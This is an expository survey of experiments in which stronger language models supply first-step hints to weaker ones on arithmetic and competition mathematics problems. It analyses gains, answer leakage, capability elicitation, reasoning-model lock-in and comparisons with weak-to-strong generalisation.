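# Partial solutions from stronger models as hints for weaker ones, and how this compares with weak-to-strong generalisation

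## Hints, prefixes and what it means to elicit a capability

In a typical hint experiment, a stronger language model, the helper, writes the first step of a solution, and a smaller model, the receiver, continues from there and gives the final answer. The receiver often gets more problems right this way than it does alone. Two common explanations are that the receiver already had the ability but needed help using it, and that the helper's step solved part of the problem.

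*First Step Advantage* (Jain and Shridhar, 2023) gives a typical example. Gene is sewing a quilt from souvenir T-shirts, one from each vacation. He has taken four vacations a year since he was 23 and is now 34. How many blocks will the quilt have? LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, multiplied 4 by 34 and answered 136, which wrongly counts vacations from birth. OpenAI's GPT-4, instructed to write a single equation and leave out the final answer, then provided a first line calculating that Gene had taken vacations for 34 − 23 = 11 years. Given that line, LLaMA 7B calculated 11 × 4 = 44, which is correct.

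### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a problem x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

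Every factor after the first depends on tokens already written, and ordinary generation never deletes them. Once LLaMA 7B had written that Gene took four vacations a year for 34 years, 136 was the natural continuation. To reach 44, it would have had to write that its previous sentence was wrong.

Hinting is possible because the formula doesn't depend on who wrote the earlier tokens. If the receiver's response begins with another model's words, the receiver continues from them. This opening is called a prefix, and a prefix that contains only the first step of a solution is called a first-step hint.

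A later version of Jain and Shridhar's paper has a good example of an early mistake that stays put. Twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each, and the question is the price of one cup. The model treated "half a dozen" as 0.5 and priced the plates at $3,000. Two lines later it correctly turned twenty dozen cups into 240 cups, so it could handle dozens, but it kept the $3,000 and finished at $17.50 a cup. The answer is $145. (It also added the $1,200 where it should have subtracted, so repairing the dozen alone would have given $155.)

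Models do not always carry early mistakes forward like this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) classified what a model did after errors at different points in its reasoning. The model bypassed 37.2% of early errors, corrected 29.3% and carried 33.5% forward. It carried forward 22.5% of late errors, though the difficulty of the task mattered more than the position of the error. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) instead found that later errors did more harm on grade-school word problems. A wrong number in the last of four steps cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, by 51.69%, against 14.64% for one in the second step. This is partly because the model has no later step in which to fix an error in the last one. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studied mistakes that a small model made by itself on competition mathematics.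 These often appeared early and spread through steps that each looked sensible, though the model could sometimes recover when it tried again from the same point.

### Chains of thought, samples and scores

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. In the quilt problem, it is the line about 11 years and the line that multiplies 11 by 4. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, are trained to write a long chain, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Their chains often change direction, with words such as "wait" or "alternatively", so one might expect these models to recover from bad starts.

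In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct written solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They cut the sentences that gave away the result, and in one version changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. They then placed the text at the start of a reasoning model's chain of thought, followed by the word "Alternatively". A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) was right 94.8% of the time with the unaltered text and 28.5% of the time with the altered text. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. The inserted text was nearly a whole solution, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of wrong conclusions than about the effect of a wrong first equation. Oddly, Qwen3-8B was still wrong more than a quarter of the time when given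 sound reasoning.

Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how one picks its tokens and scores its attempts. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same problem gets the same answer every time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated attempts can differ. Suppose five sampled attempts at the quilt problem, whose correct answer is 44, end in 136, 44, 136, 136 and 44. The average accuracy is 40%. A majority vote takes the most frequent answer, 136, which is wrong. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@5 counts this problem as solved.

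Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, of at least one success in eight. Under greedy decoding, the same model may fail the same problem every time. Jain and Shridhar used greedy decoding throughout, so LLaMA 7B's answer of 136 came from taking the most probable token at each step. It doesn't show whether 44 would have appeared in a few dozen samples.

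### What a prefix adds

Whatever the decoding method, the natural way to score a hint is to compare the same receiver on the same problem with and without it. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, call the difference the gain. For a receiver s, a problem x and a prefix p,

gain = q(x, p) − q(x, ∅),

where q(x, p) is the probability that s finishes correctly after p, and q(x, ∅) is the probability that it solves the problem from scratch. The second term matters because a high success rate after a prefix may only mean that the problem was easy. Gain can be negative, and it is a different thing from correctness: a valid step can leave the hard part of a problem untouched, while an incomplete one can contain the key idea.

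Suppose the receiver starts a problem well with probability a, and finishes correctly with probability r after a good start and s after a bad one. Its unaided accuracy is ar + (1 − a)s. If a correct first-step hint works as well as one of the receiver's own good starts, accuracy rises to r, a gain of (1 − a)(r − s). With a = 0.4, r = 0.7 and s = 0.1, accuracy rises from 34% to 70%. Hints should therefore help most when the receiver often starts badly but usually finishes correctly after a good start. A low value of a has two possible causes: the receiver may be able to produce the right first step but usually produce a different one, or it may hardly ever produce the right one.

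### Where the partial solution goes

The helper can give the receiver advice in the prompt. The receiver reads it with the problem, then writes the whole answer itself. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gave small models hints of this kind, which were one to three sentences long and were not allowed to state the correct option or number. But the hint writer saw the correct answer and the model's mistaken reasoning, so each hint could address the specific error.

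Advice helps large models too. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses puzzles that people posted online, some with hints from the poster. Removing the hints from 40 such puzzles lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol by 10.5 percentage points and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 15.0 points. Nearly all of the drop came from puzzles with two or more hints. Forty puzzles is a small set (15 points is six puzzles), but accuracy on the puzzles posted without hints changed by at most 1.4 points between the same two runs.

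A partial solution can also serve as the opening of the receiver's own answer, as in the quilt case, and the receiver is then likely to continue from it. With reasoning models, the text goes inside the chain of thought. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, took the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a stronger model's reasoning and put it at the start of the receiver's thinking. They left out anything the receiver had written itself, because that might already contain an error. An opening of this length gives the receiver far more help than one equation does, but it also brings a risk of answer leakage, where the text given to the receiver contains the correct final answer.

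The remaining option is to use partial solutions as training data. Training changes the receiver's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and at test time the receiver gets only the problem, with no partial solution. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took the openings of a small reasoning model's own rare wrong solutions and rewarded the model for reaching the right answer from there. The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same problems left it at 40.7%.

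*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) trained a stronger model on prefixes written by weaker ones. The stronger model improved, even though most of the prefixes in a sample contained no useful guidance or pointed in a wrong direction. The paper attributes the improvement to the unfamiliar starting points, which moved the stronger model away from its usual approach. A gain from training on prefixes therefore doesn't prove that the prefixes contained good hints.

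### Eliciting, informing and teaching

Capability elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The ability is called latent if the model does not show it under ordinary prompting. People who test models for dangerous abilities care about this because a model that could do something harmful after a small change of prompt poses a different risk from one that could not do it at all. In practice, they use "elicitation" loosely. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes prompts that encourage a model to break a task down, choosing the best of several answers, and access to tools such as a Python interpreter, although an interpreter arguably gives the model something it did not already have.

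Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, say that training elicits a capability when it brings out structure already in the model, and teaches one when it adds structure the model lacked. Models in these two situations can have identical scores before training. In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked "What is 2 + 2?", and "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all acceptable replies. The model may be able to give any of these but have no way to tell which is wanted. A single training example settles that, and it counts as elicitation because the model could already add.

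To tell the cases apart, Donoway and colleagues count how much a model absorbs. They go through n training examples in order and add up the model's loss on each one just before it trains on it, where loss is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions. From this total they subtract what the finished model would lose on n fresh examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

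Here θᵢ₋₁ is the model before example i and θ* is the model at the end. The result, excess description length, is the amount of generalisable information the model took from the data. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, sometimes no more than one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a performance gap.

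This yardstick does not apply directly to a hint in the prompt or at the start of an answer, because such a hint changes no parameters. The hint may give the model information about one particular problem, and it is useful to call this informing rather than eliciting. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws a similar distinction in its guidelines for capability elicitation. If a model fails because it lacks a generally useful fact or piece of advice, which an evaluator could paste into every prompt, METR counts the failure as spurious and lets the evaluator fix it. If the model lacks a hint specific to the task, METR counts the failure as real. A first-step hint is written afresh for each problem, so by this standard a failure without it is real. However, METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not tested whether its categories are valid.

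A higher score after a partial solution might thus reflect an ability already present, information from the helper, or a new ability that the receiver acquired in training. Training can't explain the quilt case because LLaMA 7B's parameters were the same in both attempts, but the other two explanations both fit. A model that can multiply 4 by 34 can surely subtract 23 from 34, which suggests that GPT-4's line only redirected it. But most of the problem's difficulty lies in recognising that it calls for that subtraction, and GPT-4 supplied that step. Both explanations can also apply at once, in proportions that vary by problem.

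### The same puzzle with the roles reversed

In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a stronger model on labels or written reasoning from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The stronger model can end up more accurate than its supervisor, which is known as weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers usually measure this by performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling that the training closes. People compare this with hinting because in both cases a modest contribution from one model accompanies a larger improvement in another, and a tempting explanation is that the ability was latent in the model that improved. However, after weak-to-strong training the stronger model is tested without help, whereas a model given a first-step hint has the helper's text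 in its context while it answers.

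## The first-step experiment on arithmetic word problems

The quilt problem comes from a paper that Jain and Shridhar first posted in 2023. They published a revised version, with Moritz Miller and Niket Tandon, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025. They hypothesised that small models can solve a problem if they get the first step right.

### The problems and the hints

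Most of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write the problems for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Jain and Shridhar used the 1,319 problems in its test set.

They also used SVAMP, a set of 1,000 easier problems. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) introduced it in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* after finding that a model could answer nearly 78% of the problems in an older collection even when the question was deleted. To build the set, they varied 100 simple problems, for example by adding an irrelevant number or changing who gives pencils to whom.

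As in the quilt problem, the prompt asked the helper for one equation and no final answer. The paper's example asks how many hours Thomas trains in total if he trains 5 hours a day for a 30-day month and then for another 12 days. The helper wrote that the hours for the first month are 5 hours/day × 30 days, without calculating the product. This is one of two good ways to begin. A worked solution elsewhere in the paper first adds 30 and 12 to get 42 days, then multiplies by 5. A first-step hint therefore commits the receiver to a plan, even when it gives no number.

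The helpers were LLaMA2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The six receivers had between 2 and 7 billion parameters.

In the quilt problem, the unaided solution wrongly calculated 136 vacations, then used that number to get 136 blocks and 136 shirts. Those later steps would have been correct if the first number had been right. The hint left only one multiplication to do, so GPT-4 had written half the equations in the solution.

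The helper's share can be much smaller. In another of the paper's examples, the problem is to find how many days 105 grams of toothpaste will last a family. The father uses 3 grams per brushing, the mother 2, and Anne and her brother 1 each, and everyone brushes three times a day. The hint is that Anne and her brother together use 1 + 1 = 2 grams. The receiver then found that the whole family uses 7 grams per brushing and 21 per day, and that 105 ÷ 21 = 5 days. A model that can do those steps can also add 1 and 1, so if a hint like this makes a difference, it must do so by starting the receiver on a workable route.

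### How much the receivers improved

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, for five of the six receivers.

| Receiver | No hint | Hint from LLaMA2-70B | Hint from GPT-3.5 | Hint from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 10.53 | 19.48 | 21.00 | 23.27 |
| OLMo-7B | 13.64 | 28.20 | 36.54 | 37.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.25 | 46.17 | 48.82 | 49.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 46.55 | 52.23 | 59.43 | 63.45 |
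| Phi-3-mini | 76.95 | 75.10 | 77.39 | 80.27 |

Jain and Shridhar emphasise that GPT-4's hints doubled or nearly tripled some scores, but a low score is easier to double than a high one. Another measure is the net share of each receiver's failures that the hints removed. This was 32% for Gemma-7B, 28% for OLMo-7B, and between 14 and 16% for the other three. On this measure, LLaMA2-7B, whose score more than doubled, and Phi-3-mini, whose score rose by about 3 points, benefited equally.

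The table also shows how often these models fail after a good start. GPT-4 alone could solve roughly nine in ten GSM8K problems, so its first steps were presumably almost always sound. Given those steps, LLaMA2-7B still got more than three quarters of the problems wrong, and Mistral-7B got half wrong. Bad starts cause some of these models' failures, but most of the failures have another cause, or at least an additional one.

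OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the largest gain, 24 points, which is the figure given in the paper's abstract. This gain is also the hardest to interpret. Alone, OLMo-7B scored 18.6% on SVAMP, hardly better than on GSM8K, although SVAMP is much easier. LLaMA2-7B, by comparison, scored 38.0% on SVAMP and 10.53% on GSM8K. Hints from LLaMA2-70B, the weakest helper, raised OLMo-7B's SVAMP score by 22.3 points, but no other receiver's by more than 3.6. OLMo-7B seems to have had some trouble besides arithmetic, perhaps with following the format of a worked answer, that almost any sensible opening line might fix. Giving it an opening line with no mathematical content would have been a good way to test this.

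### Better and worse helpers

Every receiver in the table did better with GPT-3.5's hints than with LLaMA2-70B's, and better still with GPT-4's. A small extension of the earlier formula shows why. The receiver starts well with probability a, and finishes correctly with probability r after a good start and s after a bad one. If the helper's first step is good with probability h, accuracy with the hint is hr + (1 − h)s, and the gain is

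(h − a)(r − s).

A hint replaces the receiver's own first step, so the gain depends on how much better the helper is at first steps. If the helper is worse at them than the receiver, h is smaller than a and the gain is negative.

Hints from LLaMA2-70B seem to have hurt Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Phi-3-mini is better at these problems than LLaMA2-70B despite being far smaller, so a larger helper is not necessarily a stronger one. With the hints, Phi-3-mini's GSM8K accuracy fell from 76.95% to 75.10%, a net loss of about 24 of 1,319 problems. A score near 76% on that many problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the drop could be chance. But the same helper also lowered Phi-3-mini's SVAMP score, from 86.3% to 84.2%, which makes real harm more likely.

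The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that a correct step from the helper is as useful as one of the receiver's own, and that the helper's mistakes fall at random across problems. In practice, a receiver might still get the wrong answer after a correct step if the step fits a plan it would never have chosen. A weaker helper could also be right on the problems where the receiver gets the first step wrong, so its hints would help more than the formula predicts.

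### Helping at the first step or later

In the 2023 version of the paper, the researchers also used people as helpers and fine-tuned models as receivers, and they tried intervening at later steps. Intervening at the first step helped most. This fits Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 warning that a solution that goes off course soon becomes impossible to recover, because the model has no way to correct its own errors.

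However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hint's position from the effect of what the receiver has already written. When a helper intervenes at the third step, the receiver has already written two. In the quilt problem, a helper that intervened at the second step could only build on the receiver's 4 × 34 = 136 or contradict it. A late hint can fail for this reason even if it supplies the hardest step in the problem.

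The mix of problems also changes, because only problems with at least five steps have a fifth step. Longer problems tend to be harder, which would lower accuracy, but a late hint leaves the receiver fewer steps to get wrong.

A cleaner test would keep everything before the hint correct. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, come close to this. They cut a model's solution at many points and sampled completions from each point, usually 128, to estimate the probability of finishing correctly. They call this probability the potential, and the change in it from one point to the next measures how much the text in between was worth to the model. If c₍<t₎ is the part of the chain of thought before token t, they prove that over a model's own correct solutions

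E[pot(c₍<t₎; x)] ≤ E[pot(c₍<t+1₎; x)].

On average, then, a longer opening from a correct solution helps at least as much as a shorter one. If late interventions helped less in the 2023 test, the likely reason is that they came after mistakes. Such a result does not imply that later steps are easy or unimportant.

The theorem does not determine which step adds the most, and this varies. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, between 36 and 62% of correct solutions, depending on the model, contained a sharp rise in potential over a short stretch of text. These rises did not always come where a person would expect. In one solution, Qwen2.5-1.5B's chances of success rose only slightly as it completed the parts that looked hardest. It still had to calculate one more quantity and add two numbers, which was considerably harder for it.

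Some later evidence suggests that bad starts matter in reasoning models too. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 attempts at each of 60 AIME questions and made the model answer immediately after its first stretch of reasoning, defined as everything before the first "Alternatively". They compared these early answers with the final answers the model reached when it carried on. For the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was on average 40% lower when the early answer was wrong. The drop was 43% on the hardest group of questions and 33% on the easiest.

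Some of that drop surely reflects difficulty, since both answers are more likely to be wrong on a hard question, and sorting the questions into three groups only partly removes this effect. A first stretch of this kind can also contain a complete attempt at the question, which is far more than one equation. The comparison also doesn't measure how much a correct step would have helped later on.

So the 2023 result is a reasonable guide to when to help if we don't know where the receiver will go wrong. But it is weak evidence that the first step is the hardest, since in the toothpaste problem the first step was the easiest.

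### Whether the hints gave away the answer

If the helper ignored its instructions and wrote the final answer, scores would rise without any reasoning by the receiver. Jain and Shridhar checked for this leakage on 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set. They compared the result of the helper's first step with the final answer, and the two differed in 999 cases.

This rules out the simplest form of cheating on GSM8K, in which the helper's equation ends in the answer and the receiver copies it. Even if the helper leaked the answer on 1% of the test problems, ten times the measured rate, that could not account for gains of 3 to 24 points.

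The check is a poor measure of how much of the work the helper did. In the quilt problem, GPT-4's hint passes because 11 is not the final answer, even though the hint contains the one idea that the receiver had missed. A comparison of numbers could also miss an expression without a result. For example, "(34 − 23) × 4" is the whole solution apart from the arithmetic, but it does not contain the final answer, 44. This is plausible because the helper left a product uncalculated in its line about Thomas, though a helper that followed its instructions would not have combined two steps.

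Jain and Shridhar sorted the GSM8K problems by length to test whether the gains came mainly from two-step problems, where a single equation is half the solution. With GPT-4's hints, Mistral-7B improved at every length from two steps to eight. In an eight-step problem the receiver still has about seven steps to do, so completing nearly finished solutions can't fully explain the gains.

On SVAMP, a first-step hint can reveal the answer, because many of the problems take only one step. Jain and Shridhar argue that hints can't do this because every problem takes at least two steps, but that is true only of GSM8K. Patel and colleagues excluded any SVAMP problem that needed more than two operations, and their problems need 1.24 on average, so about three quarters must need only one. In one of their examples, Jack has 8 pens and gives 3 to Mary, and the question is how many he has left. The first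 equation, 8 − 3 = 5, already gives the answer.

The leakage check didn't include any SVAMP problems either. If GPT-4 had written out the finished equation each time, a receiver that copied the result would have scored about 76% or more. LLaMA2-7B reached only 48.2% and Mistral-7B 73.4%. GPT-4 may often have withheld the result, as instructed, or the receivers may have kept calculating after the problem was finished. Either way, most SVAMP problems have no steps left after the first, so they can't test how well a receiver continues from it, and the GSM8K results deserve much more weight.

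### Old models and easy problems

These receivers are old, and both datasets are easy by present standards. When GSM8K was new, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from models fine-tuned on its training problems and estimated that reaching 80% would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters. Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, scored within about 3 points of 80%.

Newer small models score much higher than the rest of the table. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists GSM8K scores of 75.2% for Olmo 3 7B and 84.2% for Qwen3 8B. The comparison is rough because the test conditions differ from Jain and Shridhar's, but Olmo 3 7B without hints scores about twice as high as OLMo-7B did with GPT-4's hints. The best models have passed 90%, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) treats a benchmark at that level as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between strong models.

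Repeating the experiment on GSM8K with current receivers would reveal little, because a first-step hint can't add much to a score of 84%. *HintMR* (2026) tested newer small models on four sets of harder mathematics problems, which leave more room for improvement, using hints from either a large model or a fine-tuned small one. The gains were largest on AIME 2024, where the small models scored extremely low without hints. Gains were smaller but consistent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and only some models improved on AIME 2025.

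## The view that the smaller model could already solve the problem

Jain and Shridhar argue that first-step hints help because small models often have the ability to solve a problem but start it wrongly and then can't recover. On this view, LLaMA 7B could already solve the problem about Gene's vacations, and GPT-4's line about his 11 years of vacations only kept it from starting wrongly.

The earlier formula, ar + (1 − a)s, helps in examining this claim. A hypothetical model starts right 40% of the time (a), and finishes correctly after 50% of its right starts (r) and 2% of its wrong ones (s). Its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.02, or 21.2%. If its share of right starts rises to 95% and nothing else changes, its accuracy becomes 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 47.6%. Accuracy more than doubles, although the model is no better at anything after the first step.

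The hint results allow a rough estimate of these numbers for real models. Suppose that GPT-4's first steps were always right and that a wrong start leaves a 2% chance of success. Mistral-7B's GSM8K scores with and without hints then imply that it already started correctly about 80% of the time, and LLaMA2-7B's scores imply about 40%. Wrong starts would account for a third of Mistral-7B's failures and two thirds of LLaMA2-7B's, though LLaMA2-7B would still fail most of those problems from a good start.

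Two different models can both average 40% right starts. One has a 40% chance of starting right on every problem, so a hint only gives it right starts more often. The other always starts right on 40% of problems and never on the rest, where a hint gives it a start it doesn't produce by itself. Both score 21.2% with a single attempt, but with 35 attempts per problem, the first solves practically everything at least once and the second solves about 70%.

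### Thirty-five attempts at each problem

Jain and Shridhar sampled up to 35 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and GPT-4, and measured pass@k. Mistral-7B was nearly 50 points behind GPT-4 with one sample but less than 10 points behind with 35, while GPT-4's score hardly rose. They conclude that the small model understands how to answer but has trouble picking the right chain of thought on the first attempt.

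GPT-4 solves about nine in ten of these problems, so Mistral-7B must have found the right answer to roughly eight in ten, far more than the half it solved with GPT-4's hints. Many of the problems it failed with a hint were therefore ones it could sometimes solve alone.

However, a weak model can look strong when it gets 35 attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95³⁵, or about 83%, chance of solving it at least once in 35 attempts. Jain and Shridhar's result shows both high coverage and very poor reliability.

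Some of the successes may also be luck. The quilt problem contains the numbers 4, 23 and 34, and there are 68 ways to combine three numbers with the four arithmetic operations. A program that picked one at random each time would have about a 40% chance of picking (34 − 23) × 4 at least once in 35 attempts. A language model guesses better than chance, so it could find this expression more often without understanding the problem.

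The test also doesn't show where the errors occur. A sample that begins with 34 − 23 = 11 and then gets the multiplication wrong counts as a failure, as does one that begins with 4 × 34. Supporting the claim about starts would require checking the first equation in every sample and comparing how often the model solved the problem after a correct one and after an incorrect one. Jain and Shridhar report only the share of problems with a correct final answer.

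### Asking how to start

Jain and Shridhar have better evidence about how models start a solution, which comes from a prompt they call QuestCoT. The model writes a question about how to begin, answers it, and then continues. In the quilt problem, the question was how many years Gene had been on vacation. By answering it, a small model produced on its own the step that GPT-4 had given as a hint, and then solved the problem.

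QuestCoT uses no larger model. Its prompt contains four worked examples, as the ordinary prompt does, and differs only in the added question. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K and compares the gains from QuestCoT and from GPT-4's hints.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | QuestCoT | QuestCoT gain as a share of the hint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 7.50 | 8.76 | 12% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 10.53 | 15.10 | 36% |
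| OLMo-7B | 13.64 | 19.40 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.25 | 45.47 | 56% |
| Gemma-7B | 46.55 | 48.21 | 10% |
| Phi-3-mini | 76.95 | 78.92 | 59% |

Jain and Shridhar tested QuestCoT on seven models and four datasets, and 26 of the 28 scores improved. The largest gain was OLMo-7B's on SVAMP, from 18.6% to 27.2%. The two losses were small. LLaMA2-7B fell from 41.43% to 40.90% on ASDiv, a set of 2,305 varied word problems. Gemma-7B fell from 79.44% to 78.22% on MultiArith, a loss of about two of its 180 problems. Several of the gains are no larger than these losses, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single score.

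These gains are good evidence that the models had some unused ability. The same text goes into every prompt, so by METR's standard this is elicitation, not a hint about a particular problem. The placement of the question also seems to help. QuestCoT beat an older method that asks a question before every step, and it did so with every model in the comparison. After reading more than 100 solutions, Jain and Shridhar concluded that the additional questions gave errors more chances to spread.

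The QuestCoT paper also says that the method performs similarly to guidance from an expert model, but this is only sometimes true. It holds for Mistral-7B, which reached 46.17% with hints from LLaMA2-70B. It clearly fails for Gemma-7B, which gained less than 2 points by asking itself a question and nearly 17 from GPT-4's hints. The QuestCoT results don't show whether a better prompt could have elicited the other 15 points or whether GPT-4 did work that Gemma-7B could not do.

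OLMo-1B, the smallest model tested, scored 3% with the ordinary prompt and 3.5% with QuestCoT. It couldn't follow the instruction to open with a question, and its solutions looked much the same under both prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a better start would have helped, but it does show that a model needs a certain level of ability to prompt itself this way.

According to the paper's main text, the worked examples came from the test set, but according to captions in the appendix, they came from the training set. If the main text is right, the prompts revealed the answers to four test problems. This would hardly affect the comparison, since both prompts used the same examples and four problems are only 0.3% of GSM8K's test set.

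### Early commitments in reasoning models

Reasoning models often reconsider, so their first steps ought to matter less. Liao and colleagues' experiment, which forced an early answer, gives rough values for the two finishing rates in the formula. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct final answer 79.7% of the time when its early answer was right and 39.7% of the time when it was wrong. The 2% in the invented example would be far too low for a model like this.

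The model recovers from wrong early answers much less often on hard questions. It reached the correct answer after 63.9% of its wrong early answers on questions it usually got right, but after only 14.0% on questions it got right at most a third of the time. Even when its early answer to these hard questions was right, its final answer was right only 56.7% of the time, so it often abandoned a correct result. Liao and colleagues excluded questions that the model solved in all 64 attempts or in none, which left 38 of the 60. Their results therefore cover only problems it sometimes solved, and don't show whether a good start would help with those it never solved.

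Larger models were more accurate when Liao and colleagues put a nearly complete solution with an altered result into the chain of thought. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 85.8% right, and the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, got 78.7%. Both scored 100% with the unaltered text. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 64.4% right with the altered text, more than twice the score of the 7-billion-parameter one.

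A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether the model already has the ability, because the model wrote every opening itself. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 openings of 512 tokens for each problem and scored them with a separate model trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning. The reasoning model then completed only the 16 highest-scoring openings, and a majority vote decided the answer. Across four mathematics and science benchmarks, this beat 16 ordinary samples by 0.9 to 3.3 points for the six models tested. It roughly matched the vote of all 64 full samples while using less than 30% of the tokens.

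The judge added no text to the solutions, but it added information about which openings were promising. The gains are modest, perhaps because a majority vote already outweighs many of the bad starts. So the experiment shows that these models can write better openings than they usually do, but it gives little reason to expect that better openings alone would raise their scores much.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun, Half Done*, found larger effects in single attempts. They used AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each problem they collected four correct and four incorrect solutions from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, kept the first 15% of each solution, and had the same model write eight continuations. Openings from incorrect solutions lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and openings from correct ones raised it by up to 20.2. Adding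 "wait" or "however" after a bad opening, to encourage the model to reconsider, recovered at most 9.2 points. They call this influence of the opening on the result the beginning lock-in effect.

A strength of the design is that both kinds of opening come from the same model and the same problems, so the difference can't be due to a helper's knowledge or to problem difficulty. But 15% of a long chain of thought can be hundreds of tokens or more, and may include most of the important ideas. Lock-in after that much text doesn't imply that a single equation would have the same effect.

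Sun and colleagues used the finding to design a training method, PPPO, that adjusts a model only on the opening part of its solutions. The part grows from 15% to 35% during training. The method improved accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 18.02% and used about a quarter of the training tokens. If training on openings alone improves final answers, the models presumably could already finish many solutions that they had not been starting well. (The inference isn't watertight, because openings and endings depend on the same parameters, so training on one can also improve the other.)

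*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) also reports that coding agents, which write and edit software over many steps, are most uncertain in their early steps, and that their later actions depend heavily on their earlier ones. *FoE* (2026) finds that when a reasoning model works out several solutions in one chain of thought, the first tends to be the best. This second finding partly conflicts with the idea that models start badly and only need another chance. Within a single chain, a further attempt comes after all the earlier text, including its mistakes.

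### How training can close off a good start

A model might fail to use a start that it could finish because it was trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) studied the method's effect on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 7 − 9 + 5. A computer can list every solution to such a problem, which is impossible for ordinary word problems.

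They grouped the solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and split the probability of solving a problem by way of an opening b:

P(solve via b) = P(start with b) × P(finish | b)

Between steps 50 and 275 of training, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy with one attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. But the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%, and its pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The model had become more reliable on some problems but no longer solved some that it could solve before.

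Most of the change came at the first operation. Zhou and Li found that the trained model gave valid solutions a lower probability, and that the drop per token was 16 times larger before the first operation than after it. When they gave the model only an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", its rate of completing a valid solution of that kind rose from 1.8% to 21.2%.

Zhou and Li tested 28 openings that the model had used successfully at step 50 but that led to no valid solution in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the step-275 model completed valid solutions 52.9% of the time, about as often as the step-50 model. This is the pattern Jain and Shridhar describe, in which a model can finish a solution but does not start it.

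A simple approximation explains how training can have this effect. If q is the probability of an opening, μ is the chance of success after it and μ̄ is the model's average success, then training changes the model's preference for the opening in proportion to

q(μ − μ̄).

A rarely used opening has a small q, so training barely strengthens it even if it works better than average. Common openings that work gain much more, so the model comes to use the rare one even less.

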